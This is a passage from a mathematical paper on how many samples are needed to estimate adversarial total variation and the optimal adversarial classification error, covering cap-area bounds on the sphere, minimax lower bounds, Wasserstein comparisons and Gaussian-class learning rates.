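A sharper bound is available. Let θ be the angle, seen from the origin, between the centre of the cap and its edge. Then cos θ = 1 − ε²/2 and sin θ = ε√(1 − ε²/4). For ε < √2,

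c ≤ ½ (sin θ)^{d−1}.

To see why, we can slice off the cap with a flat cut, whose edge is a sphere of radius sin θ. A hemisphere of that radius, placed on the same cut, encloses the cap. A convex body has at least as much surface area as any convex body inside it, and here both have the same flat base, so the cap has at most the area of the hemisphere. That area is ½ (sin θ)^{d−1} times the area of the unit sphere. *Minimal dispersion on the sphere* (Litvak, Sonnleitner and Szczepanski, 2025) lists this bound together with a lower bound of (sin θ)^{d−1}/√(2πd) times the area of the unit sphere. The two bounds differ by a factor of only √(πd/2), about 12.5 at d = 100.

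For d = 100, the bounds on c are as follows.

| ε | Harel and Mannor's upper bound | Corrected upper bound | Sharper upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 × 10^−19 | 2.4 × 10^−17 | 3.2 × 10^−32 | 2.6 × 10^−33 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 × 10^−13 | 2.1 × 10^−8 | 2.0 × 10^−10 | 1.6 × 10^−11 |
| 1 | 1.4 × 10^−11 | 3.7 × 10^−6 | 3.3 × 10^−7 | 2.6 × 10^−8 |

At ε = 0.9, the cap is at least 130 times as large as the printed bound allows. At ε = 0.5, the printed bound is true despite the faulty lemma, because Ball's general bound is very loose for small caps. The sharper bound implies that the printed bound holds for all ε up to about 0.75 in every dimension d ≥ 2. For larger ε, the printed bound fails once d is large enough.

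### How large the sample must be

Since the mean estimate is at least (1 − c)^n, it cannot fall to 0.1 until n reaches about 2.3/c.

We can also bound the mean estimate from above, using the König–Egerváry theorem. A minimum cover has M points and touches every close pair. The number of neighbours that a point has in the other sample is binomial with mean nc, so its standard deviation is at most √(nc). If every point had exactly nc neighbours, M points could touch at most M·nc of the n·nc pairs, which would force M to equal n. Some points have more neighbours than average, but the expected excess is at most ½√(nc) per point, or n√(nc) over both samples. This gives n·nc ≤ E[M]·nc + n√(nc), and therefore

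(1 − c)^n ≤ E[T] ≤ 1/√(nc).

So 100/c points per class are enough for a mean estimate of at most 0.1. Combined with the two bounds on c, this brackets the required sample size:

| Dimension d | ε = 0.5: necessary | ε = 0.5: sufficient | ε = 1: necessary | ε = 1: sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,200 | 5.4 × 10^5 | 16 | 2,900 |
| 20 | 4.5 × 10^6 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 70 | 17,000 |
| 50 | 1.3 × 10^16 | 4.9 × 10^18 | 5,300 | 2.0 × 10^6 |
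| 100 | 7.1 × 10^31 | 3.9 × 10^34 | 7.0 × 10^6 | 3.8 × 10^9 |
| 3,072 | about 10^968 | about 10^972 | about 10^192 | about 10^196 |

Each added dimension multiplies the sample size needed by about 1/sin θ, which is 2.07 at ε = 0.5 and 1.15 at ε = 1. With 5,000 points per class, as in CIFAR-10, the mean estimate stays above 0.1 in dimensions 11 and higher at ε = 0.5, and in dimensions 50 and higher at ε = 1.

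The upper bound on E[T] also shows that the error in the cap lemma makes Theorem 4 false for some thresholds. For d = 100, ε = 0.9 and η = 0.5, the printed upper limit is 2.1 × 10^12 points per class. At that size, a point has at least 33 neighbours in the other sample on average, so the mean estimate is at most 0.18, whereas the theorem implies that T exceeds 0.5 with near certainty. Correcting the lemma lowers the limit to 1.2 × 10^7 points, and the sharper cap bound raises it to 1.2 × 10^9.

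The covering number of the sphere, the smallest number of caps of radius ε that cover it, is at least 1/c, since each cap covers only a fraction c of the sphere. A covering bound from Litvak and colleagues implies that about 1,100/c caps are enough at d = 100. Most points in the first sample can be matched only when the second sample has roughly as many points as a covering has caps.

### Distances near √2

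The caps are so small because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies at nearly the same distance from any given point. Let x and y be independent uniform points on the sphere. We can rotate the sphere so that x lies on the first axis, which makes the inner product ⟨x, y⟩ the first coordinate of y. The squares of the d coordinates of y sum to 1 and have equal means, so each has mean 1/d. The inner product has mean 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is 1/√d. Since the distance between x and y is √(2 − 2⟨x, y⟩), it is usually close to √2 ≈ 1.414. About 95% of distances lie between 1.27 and 1.55 for d = 100, and between 1.39 and 1.44 for d = 3,072.

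Mathematicians call this the concentration of distances, and it also occurs outside the sphere. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates it with 10,000 distances between points drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. In 300 dimensions, none of the distances is below 20 and most are around 25.

A sample of n points per class contains n² pairs with one point from each class, so some pairs will be unusually close. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) shows how close they get as n and d grow. If ln n grows more slowly than d, even the smallest and largest angles between points approach 90 degrees, so all distances approach √2. If n grows like e^{βd} for some β > 0, the smallest angle approaches a limit below 90 degrees whose sine is e^{−2β}, or n^{−2/d}. The smallest angle shrinks to zero only when ln n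 grows faster than d.

For d = 100 and ε = 0.5, the formula n^{−2/d} = sin θ gives a sample size n of order 10^16 for the first close pair to appear. Giving most points a partner takes about the square of that sample size. (Similarly, a small group is likely to contain a shared birthday, even though any particular person in it probably doesn't share theirs.) With 10^15 points per class, there is at least a 96% chance that no pair lies within 0.5, in which case the estimate is exactly 1.

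At realistic sample sizes, the estimate falls from near 1 to near 0 over a narrow range of thresholds. With 5,000 points per class and d = 100, its mean is at least 0.998 at ε = 1. At ε = 1.3, the average point has about 300 neighbours in the other sample, and the mean estimate is below 0.06. In 3,072 dimensions the drop occurs even closer to √2, and at ε = 1.33 the probability that the two samples contain any close pair is still below 2%. The two classes have the same distribution, so the position of the drop reflects the dimension and the sample size rather than a difference between the classes.

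The samples also don't form two clusters, because points of the same class are just as far from one another as points of different classes. The matching estimate uses only pairs from different classes, so it gives the same value, 1, for two truly separate classes and for one class sampled too thinly. One can check for thin sampling by randomly splitting the sample of a single class into two halves and computing the matching estimate between them. The true value is 0, so any positive estimate is sampling error. On the sphere with d = 100 and ε = 1, two halves of 2,500 points give an estimate of at least 0.999 on average.

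### Error 0 on the sample and ½ on the distributions

The two classes have the same distribution, so the optimal adversarial error is ½ at every attack budget, including zero. The lowest adversarial error on a sample, ½(1 − T), can be far lower. Suppose an attacker may move each input by up to r = 0.5, half the radius of the sphere, so that ε = 1. With d = 100 and 5,000 points per class, the sample error averages less than 0.1%. With d = 3,072 and r = 0.665, it is exactly 0 in more than 98% of samples. Someone who relied on these sample errors would wrongly conclude that nearly perfect classification is possible, even against large attacks.

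The classifier that has error 0 on the sample labels everything within r of a first-class training point "first" and everything else "second". A new input from the first class almost never lies within r of a training point. For d = 100 and r = 0.5, the probability is below 5,000 × 3.2 × 10^−32. The classifier therefore labels almost every new input "second", including those from the first class, so its error is ½. A test set of a few hundred new examples would show this.

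Repeating the matching estimate on fresh samples of the same size does not easily reveal its error, because the result is again close to 1. By McDiarmid's inequality, the estimate is rarely far from its mean, but here the mean is wrong by almost the greatest possible amount. Agreement between repeated estimates is therefore no evidence that they are accurate. The bootstrap correction does not help either, because it estimates the bias as 0 whenever the samples contain no close pair.

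## Why no other estimator avoids the exponential cost

Harel and Mannor's Theorems 3 and 4 concern only the matching estimate. Theorem 3 is the box-counting bound on its error, and Theorem 4 is the lower bound for the uniform distribution on the sphere. In Remark 3.2, Dohmatob nevertheless calls it a direct consequence of these theorems that the matching algorithm "(or any other algorithm)" for computing TV_ε from samples will typically suffer from the curse of dimensionality. Harel and Mannor also call the exponential rate "unavoidable" without further assumptions, but they support this only with Theorem 4.

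The sphere example cannot rule out other estimators. Both classes have the same distribution, so an estimator that always answers 0 is exactly right. A more sensible estimator splits each sample in half, computes the matching estimate between one half of each class, and subtracts the matching estimate between the two halves of the first class. Because P = Q in this example, both matching estimates have the same mean, so their difference is 0 on average at every sample size and in every dimension.

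To rule out all estimators, we need two situations that produce nearly the same data but have very different values of TV_ε. Such situations exist, so Dohmatob's conclusion is correct even though the cited theorems do not imply it.

### Samples without repeated points

Suppose both classes put all their mass on M points, any two of which are more than ε apart. Two draws then lie within ε of each other only if they are the same point, so TV_ε(P, Q) = TV(P, Q). Any method that estimates TV_ε must therefore also estimate ordinary total variation on M points.

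This is hard when the sample is too small to contain the same point twice. Let M be even, choose half of the points at random, and consider two cases:

- In the equal case, both classes are uniform on the chosen half. TV_ε is 0, and the optimal adversarial error is ½.
- In the disjoint case, the first class is uniform on the chosen half and the second class is uniform on the other half. TV_ε is 1, and the optimal adversarial error is 0 for an attack budget of ε/2.

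We draw n points from each class. In both cases, if all 2n points are different, every ordered selection of 2n different points from the M points is equally likely, because we chose the half at random. Such a sample therefore contains no information about which case produced it.

An estimator can distinguish the two cases only if some point is drawn more than once. In the equal case, there are n(2n − 1) pairs of draws, and each pair coincides with probability 2/M, so a repetition occurs with probability at most 4n²/M. In the disjoint case, only draws from the same class can coincide, so a repetition occurs with probability at most 2n²/M. We can therefore couple the data from the two cases so that they are identical with probability at least 1 − 4n²/M.

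When the data are identical, the estimator gives the same answer t in both cases. Its errors are |t − 0| and |t − 1|, which add up to at least 1. The expected errors in the two cases therefore add up to at least 1 − 4n²/M, and the larger one is at least

½(1 − 4n²/M).

With n = √M/10 samples per class, the bound is 0.48. Always answering ½ gives an error of 0.5, so no estimator can do much better than that with this many samples. The bound is an average over the random choice of the half, so for every estimator it holds for at least one particular choice. It holds regardless of computing power, and even if the M points are known in advance.

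The subtraction method fails here for the same reason as the other estimators. If no point repeats, the matching estimate is 1 both between the classes and within the first class, so subtracting gives 0. That is correct in the equal case but has the largest possible error in the disjoint case.

As with the diagonal segments, requiring P and Q to have densities does not avoid the exponential cost, because we can spread the mass of each point evenly over a tiny ball without changing TV_ε.

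### From √M to M/log M

For these two cases, √M is the right order. A point that appears in both classes proves we are in the equal case, and such points become common once n is well above √M. A harder pair of cases gives a much stronger bound.

Suppose we know that the second class is uniform on all M points. In the first class, point i has probability U_i/M, where the U_i are independent copies of a random variable U with mean 1. (A small rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1.) The total variation between the classes is close to half the mean of |U − 1|. We can try to estimate it from how often two draws land on the same point, how often three do, and so on. The expected number of groups of k draws that land on the same point depends on the k-th moment of U, the mean of U^k.

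Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019), in *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model*, use a strategy of Valiant and Valiant and of Wu and Yang to construct two distributions for U. The distributions' moments agree up to a chosen order, but the mean of |U − 1| is close to 0 for one and at least 1 for the other. Because the moments agree, pairs, triples and larger groups up to that order are equally common under both distributions. If the order is about log n and M is large enough compared with n log n, groups above that order are too rare to help.

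Their Proposition 10 shows that for δ up to 0.1, sufficiently large n, and M equal to a constant times (n log n)/δ, no test based on n samples can reliably distinguish TV ≤ δ from TV ≥ ¼. The probabilities of the two possible errors add up to at least 0.9. With δ = 0.05, every estimator is therefore off by at least 0.1 with probability at least 45% in one of the cases. Reliably estimating TV on M points thus requires at least on the order of M/log M samples. Unlimited data from the second class would not change this, since the argument assumes that we know its distribution.

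This order is also sufficient. In *Minimax Estimation of the L₁ Distance*, Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017) credit Valiant and Valiant with proving that it is both necessary and sufficient, and also determine the best possible error for larger samples. The L₁ distance is twice the total variation. Computing it directly from the observed frequencies has a worst-case error of order √(M/n) once n is at least of order M. The best estimator reduces this to order √(M/(n ln n)), as long as n is at most a fixed power of M.

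The improvement comes from how the estimator of Jiao and colleagues handles the kink in |p − q|, where p and q are the probabilities of the same point in the two classes. When the observed frequencies of a point are clearly different, the estimator takes their absolute difference. When they are close, random variation makes the absolute difference too large on average, which is a source of the upward bias in the matching estimate. For these points, the estimator replaces |p − q| with a polynomial of degree about ln n, because polynomials in p and q have unbiased estimates. Their analysis uses half of the data to choose the rule for each point and the other half to compute the estimate.

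When both distributions are supported on M points more than ε apart, the matching estimate equals the total variation between the observed frequencies. In the worst case, this estimate needs on the order of M samples, and no other estimator can reduce that number by more than a logarithmic factor.

### The bounds for the cube and the sphere

The largest possible M is the packing number of the space. For the unit cube with the maximum norm, this is 10^d at ε = 0.1, as before. For every ε from 0.5 to just below 1, it is 2^d, the number of corners.

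On the unit sphere with straight-line distance, the packing number is at least the smallest number of caps of radius ε that cover the sphere. The sharper cap bound from the previous section therefore gives M ≥ 2(1/sin θ)^(d−1), where sin θ = ε√(1 − ε²/4).

With √M/10 samples per class, every estimator has a worst-case expected error of at least 0.48. The following table lists this sample size alongside M/ln M, which shows how the stronger bound grows but omits its unknown constant.

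| Dimension d | Cube, ε = 0.5: √M/10 | Cube, ε = 0.5: M/ln M | Cube, ε = 0.1: √M/10 | Cube, ε = 0.1: M/ln M | Sphere, ε = 0.5: √M/10 | Sphere, ε = 0.5: M/ln M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 150 | 10^4 | 4.3 × 10^8 | 4 | 190 |
| 20 | 100 | 7.6 × 10^4 | 10^9 | 2.2 × 10^18 | 140 | 1.3 × 10^5 |
| 50 | 3.4 × 10^6 | 3.2 × 10^13 | 10^24 | 8.7 × 10^47 | 7.4 × 10^6 | 1.5 × 10^14 |
| 100 | 1.1 × 10^14 | 1.8 × 10^28 | 10^49 | 4.3 × 10^97 | 5.6 × 10^14 | 4.3 × 10^29 |
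| 3,072 | about 10^461 | about 10^921 | 10^1535 | about 10^3068 | about 10^483 | about 10^964 |

With 5,000 samples per class, as in CIFAR-10, the elementary bound rules out a useful guarantee for the cube for d ≥ 10 at ε = 0.1 and for d ≥ 32 at ε = 0.5. The bound also applies to digital images. The ten colour values 0, 28, 56, ..., 252 are more than a tenth of the scale apart, so images with only these values form a packing of 10^3072 points.

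These worst-case bounds show that, in high dimensions, no method can guarantee a good estimate of TV_ε from a moderate sample without assuming something about P and Q. They do not show that TV_ε is hard to estimate for every pair of distributions, or for photographs in particular.

### Tolerance in the threshold

Allowing a tolerance in the threshold ε does not remove the exponential growth. For distributions on a set of points, TV_ε has the same value at every ε below the smallest distance between two of the points. Any two corners of the cube are at distance 1 in the maximum norm, so in each example built on the corners, TV_ε has the same value, 0 or 1, at every ε below 1. Comparing an estimator with TV_ε at 0.3 and 0.7 instead of at 0.5 therefore makes these examples no easier.

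For a general tolerance h, points more than ε + h apart give a lower bound in the same way. But this bound hardly changes as h shrinks, whereas the sample size we found sufficient grows like h^(−d). A different arrangement of points shows that the required sample size does grow without limit as h shrinks.

Consider straight-line distance first. Place the first class on a flat sheet of dimension d − 1 and the second class on a parallel sheet at distance ε − h. The parallel segments from the counterexample to Harel and Mannor's theorem are the case d = 2 and h = 0. Choose points x_1, …, x_M on the first sheet, and let y_i be the point directly opposite x_i on the second. If x_i and x_j are a distance s apart, the distance between x_i and y_j is

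√((ε − h)² + s²).

This exceeds ε + h when s² > (ε + h)² − (ε − h)² = 4εh. At every threshold from ε − h to ε + h, x_i can then be paired with only one point of the second class, y_i. A grid with spacing slightly above √(4εh) has at least (4εh)^(−(d−1)/2) points on a sheet of side 1.

Let p_i be the probability of x_i in the first class and q_i the probability of y_i in the second. TV at all of these thresholds equals the ordinary total variation between p and q, so we can repeat the equal and disjoint cases with y_i in the role of x_i. An estimator with tolerance h must therefore estimate the ordinary total variation between distributions on M points, where M is at least (4εh)^(−(d−1)/2). With √M/10 samples per class, its worst-case expected error is at least 0.48, and the theorem on M points raises the number of samples required to order M/log M. For d = 10, ε = 0.5 and h = 0.01, M is at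 least 4.4 × 10^7.

In the maximum norm, sheets parallel to a face of the cube do not work, because each x_i has many points within ε on the other sheet. Tilting the sheets solves the problem. We give every coordinate one of k evenly spaced values between 0 and 1 − ε + h, with a spacing greater than 2h, and keep only grid points whose coordinates add up to the same number. To obtain y_i, we add ε − h to every coordinate of x_i. Two different points x_i and x_j have the same sum, so x_j is larger than x_i in some coordinate, by more than 2h. In that coordinate y_j exceeds x_i by more than ε + h, so they are too far apart to pair. The coordinate sum takes at most d(k − 1) + 1 values on the grid, so some value belongs to at least

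M = k^d / (d(k − 1) + 1)

points. This is at least k^(d−1)/d, where k is (1 − ε + h)/(2h) rounded up.

For comparison, we can use the earlier upper bound on the mean of the matching estimate, with threshold ε + h and cells of diameter 2h. With 50 samples per class for each cell, the mean lies between TV_{ε+h} and TV_{ε−h} + 0.1. For d = 10 and ε = 0.5, this gives:

| Tolerance h | Maximum norm: M | Maximum norm: sufficient samples | Straight-line distance: M | Straight-line distance: sufficient samples |
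|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,800 | 4.9 × 10^8 | 1,400 | 5.5 × 10^13 |
| 0.01 | 5.6 × 10^11 | 4.9 × 10^18 | 4.4 × 10^7 | 5.2 × 10^23 |
| 0.001 | 4.0 × 10^20 | 4.9 × 10^28 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 4.9 × 10^33 |

The necessary sample size is of order M/log M, which leaves a gap between the necessary and sufficient sample sizes in both columns. In the maximum norm, the gap grows moderately as h shrinks. Dividing h by ten multiplies M by about 10^(d−1) and the sufficient sample size by 10^d, so the exponents differ by one. There is also a factor of about (1 − ε)^(d−1), because the tilted sheets must leave room for the shift. The gap is much wider for straight-line distance, where dividing h by ten multiplies M by only 10^((d−1)/2).

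The square root comes from the geometry of a round ball. A sideways step of length s changes a distance of ε by only about s²/(2ε), so neighbouring points on a sheet must be of order √(εh) apart. Bending the sheets cannot avoid this. Suppose that x_i and y_i are at most ε − h apart for every i, while x_i and y_j are more than ε + h apart whenever i ≠ j. Expanding the squares gives

‖x_i − y_j‖² + ‖x_j − y_i‖² − ‖x_i − y_i‖² − ‖x_j − y_j‖² = 2(x_i − x_j)·(y_i − y_j).

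The left side is more than 8εh, so (x_i − x_j)·(y_i − y_j) is more than 4εh. The squared distance between the midpoints of the pairs (x_i, y_i) and (x_j, y_j) is at least this inner product. The midpoints are therefore more than √(4εh) apart, and for a fixed dimension, at most a constant times (4εh)^(−d/2) of them fit in the space. Proving a lower bound that grows like h^(−d) would require another kind of hard example. If none exists, the matching estimate or some other estimator may need far fewer samples than the cell-counting bound suggests.

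### No guarantee at one exact threshold

The situation is worse without any tolerance, because M can be as large as we like even with ε and the dimension fixed. If we set h = 0, the sheets are exactly ε apart. Each x_i is then at distance ε from y_i and farther than ε from every other point of the second class, however close together the points on each sheet are.

For any estimator and any sample size n, we can bring the expected error in one of the two cases as close to ½ as we like by choosing M much larger than 4n². So in the worst case over all P and Q, no estimator at any sample size does better than one that always answers ½. This holds for both straight-line distance and the maximum norm, in every dimension from 2 upwards, and for any threshold ε strictly between 0 and 1. It does not hold in one dimension, where the matching estimate has an error of order 1/√n for all P and Q.

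At ε = 0, the same thing happens even in one dimension. The unit interval contains any number of distinct points, so the equal and disjoint cases can be constructed without sheets. The Bayes error is ½ in the equal case and 0 in the disjoint case, so the worst-case error in estimating it is at least ¼. Jiao and colleagues cite this result from a textbook, which states that for every sample size, every estimate of the Bayes error and every positive number a, some pair of class distributions makes the expected error at least ¼ − a. Always answering ¼ has a worst-case error of ¼, since the Bayes error lies between 0 and ½.

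An estimator can still converge for each fixed pair of distributions, but not at a rate known in advance. For the Bayes error, Antos, Devroye and Györfi proved that no rate of convergence holds for all distributions.

### Comparison with Wasserstein distances

The Wasserstein distance W_p changes only slightly when every point moves slightly, so it needs no separate tolerance. On a bounded region, it can be estimated with a worst-case error that goes to zero as the sample grows. For d > 2p, the plug-in estimator, which computes W_p between the two samples, has an expected error of order at most n^(−1/d). Niles-Weed and Rigollet proved that every estimator has a worst-case error of order at least (n log n)^(−1/d). Estimating W_p to within a therefore requires a^(−d) samples, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Liang (2019), in *On the Minimax Optimality of Estimating the Wasserstein Metric*,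 independently proved a similar lower bound for W₁, with a slightly larger logarithmic gap.

The proof by Niles-Weed and Rigollet also starts from total variation on M points, but translating this to W_p is harder than translating it to TV_ε. For distributions on a packing, TV_ε gives equal weight to all mass that has to move, while W_p also depends on how far it moves. Churilov points out in *Exact Fixed-Dimensional Minimax Theory for Wasserstein Distance Estimation* that W_p^p can be a fixed multiple of TV for all distributions on a set of points only if the points are all equally far apart, which is possible for at most d + 1 points in d dimensions.

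Niles-Weed and Rigollet therefore randomly assign the M probabilities to the points of a packing. Points with too much mass then usually lie near points with too little, so most of the mass has to move only the distance between neighbours, about M^(−1/d). With high probability, W_p is at most a small multiple of this distance when TV is small enough, and at least a larger multiple when TV is at least ¼. Since n samples are not enough to tell these cases apart when M is of order n log n, the error must be of order (n log n)^(−1/d).

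It is less clear whether the logarithm belongs in the exact rate. Churilov's preprint states that some estimator achieves (n log n)^(−1/d). *Minimax Wasserstein Estimation in the Supercritical Regime* (2026) states the same result and includes 150 supporting statements checked in Lean, but the check does not cover the main theorem. The paper's argument for p = 2 also implies that the expected squared error of the plug-in estimator is smaller than order (n log n)^(−2/d) for all distributions, which contradicts its own worst-case lower bound of order n^(−2/d) for the same error. The lower bound is right, because if both classes are uniform on the cube, a sample point is typically about n^(−1/d) from its nearest neighbour in the other sample, so the plug-in estimate cannot be much smaller than that.

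*Critical-Grid Debiasing and Transport Certificates for Supercritical Minimax Wasserstein Distance Estimation* (2026) proves the rate only for special families of distributions and reduces the general case to a problem on a finite grid. Kato and Wang's *Minimax rates for estimating optimal transport distances with vanishing separation* (November 2026) still gives the general rate only up to logarithmic factors.

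Kato and Wang's main question is how much easier the problem becomes when the true distance is known to be at least some δ > 0. For d > 2p and p ≥ 2, the best worst-case error is then of order

min(n^(−1/d), n^(−2/d)/δ),

up to logarithms. If δ stays fixed, the rate improves from n^(−1/d) to n^(−2/d). Ignoring constants, an accuracy of 0.1 at d = 10 then takes 10^5 samples instead of 10^10, which is still exponential in the dimension but with half the exponent. For p = 1, there is no improvement.

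Part of their proof resembles the midpoint calculation for the sheets. They draw two independent samples of pairs from an optimal coupling and match the midpoints of the pairs. Averaging the costs of the two ways to exchange partners cancels the first-order effect of moving the points, leaving only a second-order effect.

Knowing that the true value is large does not help in the same way with TV_ε. We can put half of the first class at an extra point a and half of the second class at an extra point b, with a and b more than ε from each other and from all other points. The other halves follow either the equal or the disjoint case, so TV_ε is ½ or 1, respectively. At most n sample points per class can help distinguish the two cases. Any estimator's expected errors in the two cases still add up to at least ½(1 − 4n²/M), so with √M/10 samples per class, every estimator has an expected error of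 at least 0.24 in one of them.

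## Assumptions under which fewer samples suffice

The hard examples in the previous section show that no guarantee with fewer samples can cover all pairs of distributions, but an assumption about P and Q can exclude those examples. Some of the assumptions below make TV_ε easier to estimate, while others only make it easier to learn a good classifier, or replace TV_ε with a different quantity.

### Data of low intrinsic dimension

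The bound with a tolerance counts only the cells that contain data. If T is the matching estimate and the cells have diameter h,

TV_ε(P, Q) ≤ E[T] ≤ TV_{ε−h}(P, Q) + √(K/2n).

The proof covers only one of the two classes with cells, so K can be the covering number of whichever class is easier to cover. If that class lies on a k-dimensional face of the unit cube and we use the maximum norm, then K is (1/h)^k, regardless of the cube's dimension or the other class. With h = 0.1, the last term is at most 0.1 once each class has 5,000 points for k = 2, 5 million for k = 5, and 5 × 10^11 for k = 10. The estimator is unchanged and still estimates TV_ε. The number of samples needed now grows exponentially in k instead of d, and no estimator can avoid this, because the hard examples also fit on a k-dimensional face.

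Harel and Mannor expect that convergence will not always be slow, for instance when the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, but they offer this as intuition, without a proof.

The intrinsic dimension k does not determine K by itself, since a curve can be very long. For example, the images whose first pixels are white and whose remaining pixels are black, with at most one grey pixel in between, form a curve. If each image has 3,072 colour values, the curve runs along 3,072 edges of the cube. Covering it with cells of diameter 0.1 takes about 28,000 cells, so the bound is 1.4 million points per class even though k = 1.

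We can check from the data whether K is small enough. In the proof, √(K/2n) is only an upper bound on the mean matching estimate, at threshold h, between two independent samples of the same class. The earlier check for thin sampling measures that directly. Let S be the matching estimate, at threshold h, between two random halves of one class's sample. Smaller samples give higher estimates on average, so S errs on the safe side. With 5,000 points per class, McDiarmid's inequality then gives, with 95% confidence,

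TV_{ε−h}(P, Q) ≥ T − S − 0.07.

This bound holds in every dimension and for all P and Q. If S is small, T can't be far above the true value at the slightly smaller threshold. For data spread over a high-dimensional sphere, however, S is close to 1 and the bound is vacuous.

### Why results for smooth costs do not carry over

For some other transport costs, the simpler distribution alone can set the rate. Hundrieser, Staudt and Munk (2022) prove this in *Empirical Optimal Transport between Different Measures Adapts to Lower Complexity* for bounded costs that are Lipschitz, meaning that the cost changes at most in proportion to the distance a point moves. If one distribution lies on a k-dimensional surface with k ≥ 3, the expected error of the cost computed from samples is at most of order n^(−1/k), whatever the other distribution is. For costs with bounded upward curvature, such as the squared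 distance, the rate improves to n^(−2/k) for k ≥ 5.

When the cost is squared distance, the simpler of two distributions can determine how many samples are needed. Suppose one distribution lies in a plane and the other fills three-dimensional space. The squared distance between a point from each is the second point's squared height above the plane plus the squared distance between the points measured along the plane. The heights add the same amount to the cost of every coupling, so choosing a coupling is a two-dimensional problem.

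The general proof uses the dual problem, which searches over functions f on the simpler space. Each f comes with a partner on the other space,

f^c(y) = min over x of [c(x, y) − f(x)].

If two functions differ by at most δ everywhere, their partners also differ by at most δ. So if a finite list of functions approximates every candidate f to within δ, the partners of those functions form an equally long list that approximates every candidate's partner to within δ, however complicated the second space is. The list's length limits how far sample averages can be from their expected values. For a Lipschitz cost, the candidates are Lipschitz, and the logarithm of the list's length grows like δ^(−k).

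The step from f to its partner works for every bounded cost, including the cost that is 0 up to distance ε and 1 beyond it. The argument fails for TV_ε because it also needs a finite list of functions. The candidates for TV_ε are functions equal to 1 on a set U and 0 elsewhere. Any two of them differ by 1 somewhere, so for δ below ½ the list would need a separate function for every set U. A better proof could not remove this obstacle. The two diagonal segments in the counterexample to Harel and Mannor's theorem are one-dimensional, so the estimate for a Lipschitz cost between them would have an error of order n^(−1/2), but the matching estimate of TV_ε stays at 1 for every n while the true value is 0.

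The argument does work when one class has only finitely many possible inputs. If the first class takes I different values, we need to consider only the 2^I sets U made up of those values. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sample value of P(U) − Q(U^ε) misses the true one by t or more with probability at most 2exp(−nt²). Adding up the failure probabilities shows that

n ≥ (I ln 2 + ln 40)/t²

points per class keep the matching estimate within t of TV_ε with 95% confidence. For 100 possible inputs and t = 0.1, that is 7,300 points per class. The second class can be any distribution in any dimension, and the guarantee needs no tolerance in the threshold. Hundrieser and colleagues prove the same n^(−1/2) rate for continuous costs.

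We can also apply their theorem by replacing the jump in the cost with a ramp that rises from 0 at distance ε to 1 at distance ε + h. The resulting transport cost lies between TV_{ε+h} and TV_ε. But the ramp has slope 1/h, which raises the error to order n^(−1/k)/h. For k = 5 and h = 0.1, an error of 0.1 would require about 10^10 points, ignoring constants, compared with 5 million from counting cells directly.

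### Gaussian classes

If both classes are Gaussian with opposite means ±μ and the same covariance matrix, TV_{2r} has the closed form 1 − 2T(α*), where T(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. We then need to estimate only the mean and the covariance matrix. Suppose the covariance matrix is known to be the identity and we have N labelled examples in total. The expected squared error of the estimated mean is then d/N. Since α* is the distance from μ to the set of shifts the attacker can make, an error in μ changes α* by at most the same amount. The closed form has slope at most 0.8 in α*, so the expected error in TV_{2r} is at most 0.8√(d/N). About 64d examples are therefore enough for an expected error of at most 0.1, which is 640 for d = 10, 6,400 for d = 100 and about 200,000 for d = 3,072.

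However, the formula can be completely wrong for other distributions. In the disjoint case on the corners of a high-dimensional cube, the two classes have almost the same mean and covariance matrix, so the formula gives a value near 0 even though the true value is 1.

Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, study how well one can learn a classifier in this way when the covariance matrix is unknown too. They put the estimated mean and covariance matrix into the closed form and use the linear classifier that comes out. After n labelled examples, its adversarial error exceeds the optimum by at most order

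α* · e^(−α*²/2) · d/n,

provided that α* is not close to 0. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound for all learning methods. The required number of examples is thus proportional to the dimension.

The earlier paper *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simpler rule, which takes the estimated mean itself as the weights of a linear classifier. The error of this classifier may not approach the optimum, however many examples are used. In the earlier example with 100 coordinates, where the mean is 1 in one coordinate and 0.2 in the others, the best classifier has an error of 21.2% at r = 0.2, compared with 36% for the classifier that uses the exact mean as its weights.

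Schmidt and colleagues chose their model to make ordinary learning as easy as possible. The mean vector has length √d, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of at most a constant times d^(1/4). A single labelled example then gives a classifier with an ordinary error of at most 1%. Now let the attacker shift every coordinate by up to r, measured in standard deviations of the noise. For noise of order d^(1/4), Schmidt and colleagues prove that order r²d examples are enough for an adversarial error of 1%, as long as the attack is small compared with the mean. With fewer than order r²d/ln d examples, every learning method has an average error of at least ½(1 − 1/d), which is hardly better than guessing. (They write r²d as b²√d, where b is the budget before division by the noise.)

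Bhagoji and colleagues calculate the lowest possible loss exactly in a Bayesian version of this model. Each coordinate of μ is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/m, and the noise has variance 1. After n labelled examples, the learner's best guess of μ is μ_n, with a remaining variance of 1/(m + n) in each coordinate. For the learner, a new example of the first class then follows a Gaussian with mean μ_n and variance 1 + 1/(m + n). Averaging the closed-form loss for that Gaussian over the possible values of μ_n gives the lowest loss. The published formula leaves out the extra variance 1/(m + n), but omitting it makes little difference when m + n is large.

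For d = 3,072, m = 20 and r = 0.056, a quarter of the typical size of a coordinate of μ, the corrected formula gives:

| Labelled examples | Lowest adversarial error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19% |
| 2 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 0.04% |
| mean known exactly | below 10^−23 |

One example is enough for an ordinary error of 0.4%, so at the dimension of a small photograph the attack raises the number of examples needed from one to about three. The last row also shows that TV_{2r} is practically 1 in this model. Anyone who knows the model can work this out without data, but still needs examples to find a good classifier. Learning is therefore harder than estimation here, whereas estimation was the obstacle in the worst cases of the previous section.

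### Smooth class probabilities

Much weaker assumptions than Gaussian classes still give a definite rate for learning. Let η(x) be the probability that an input at x belongs to the first class. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, make three main assumptions:

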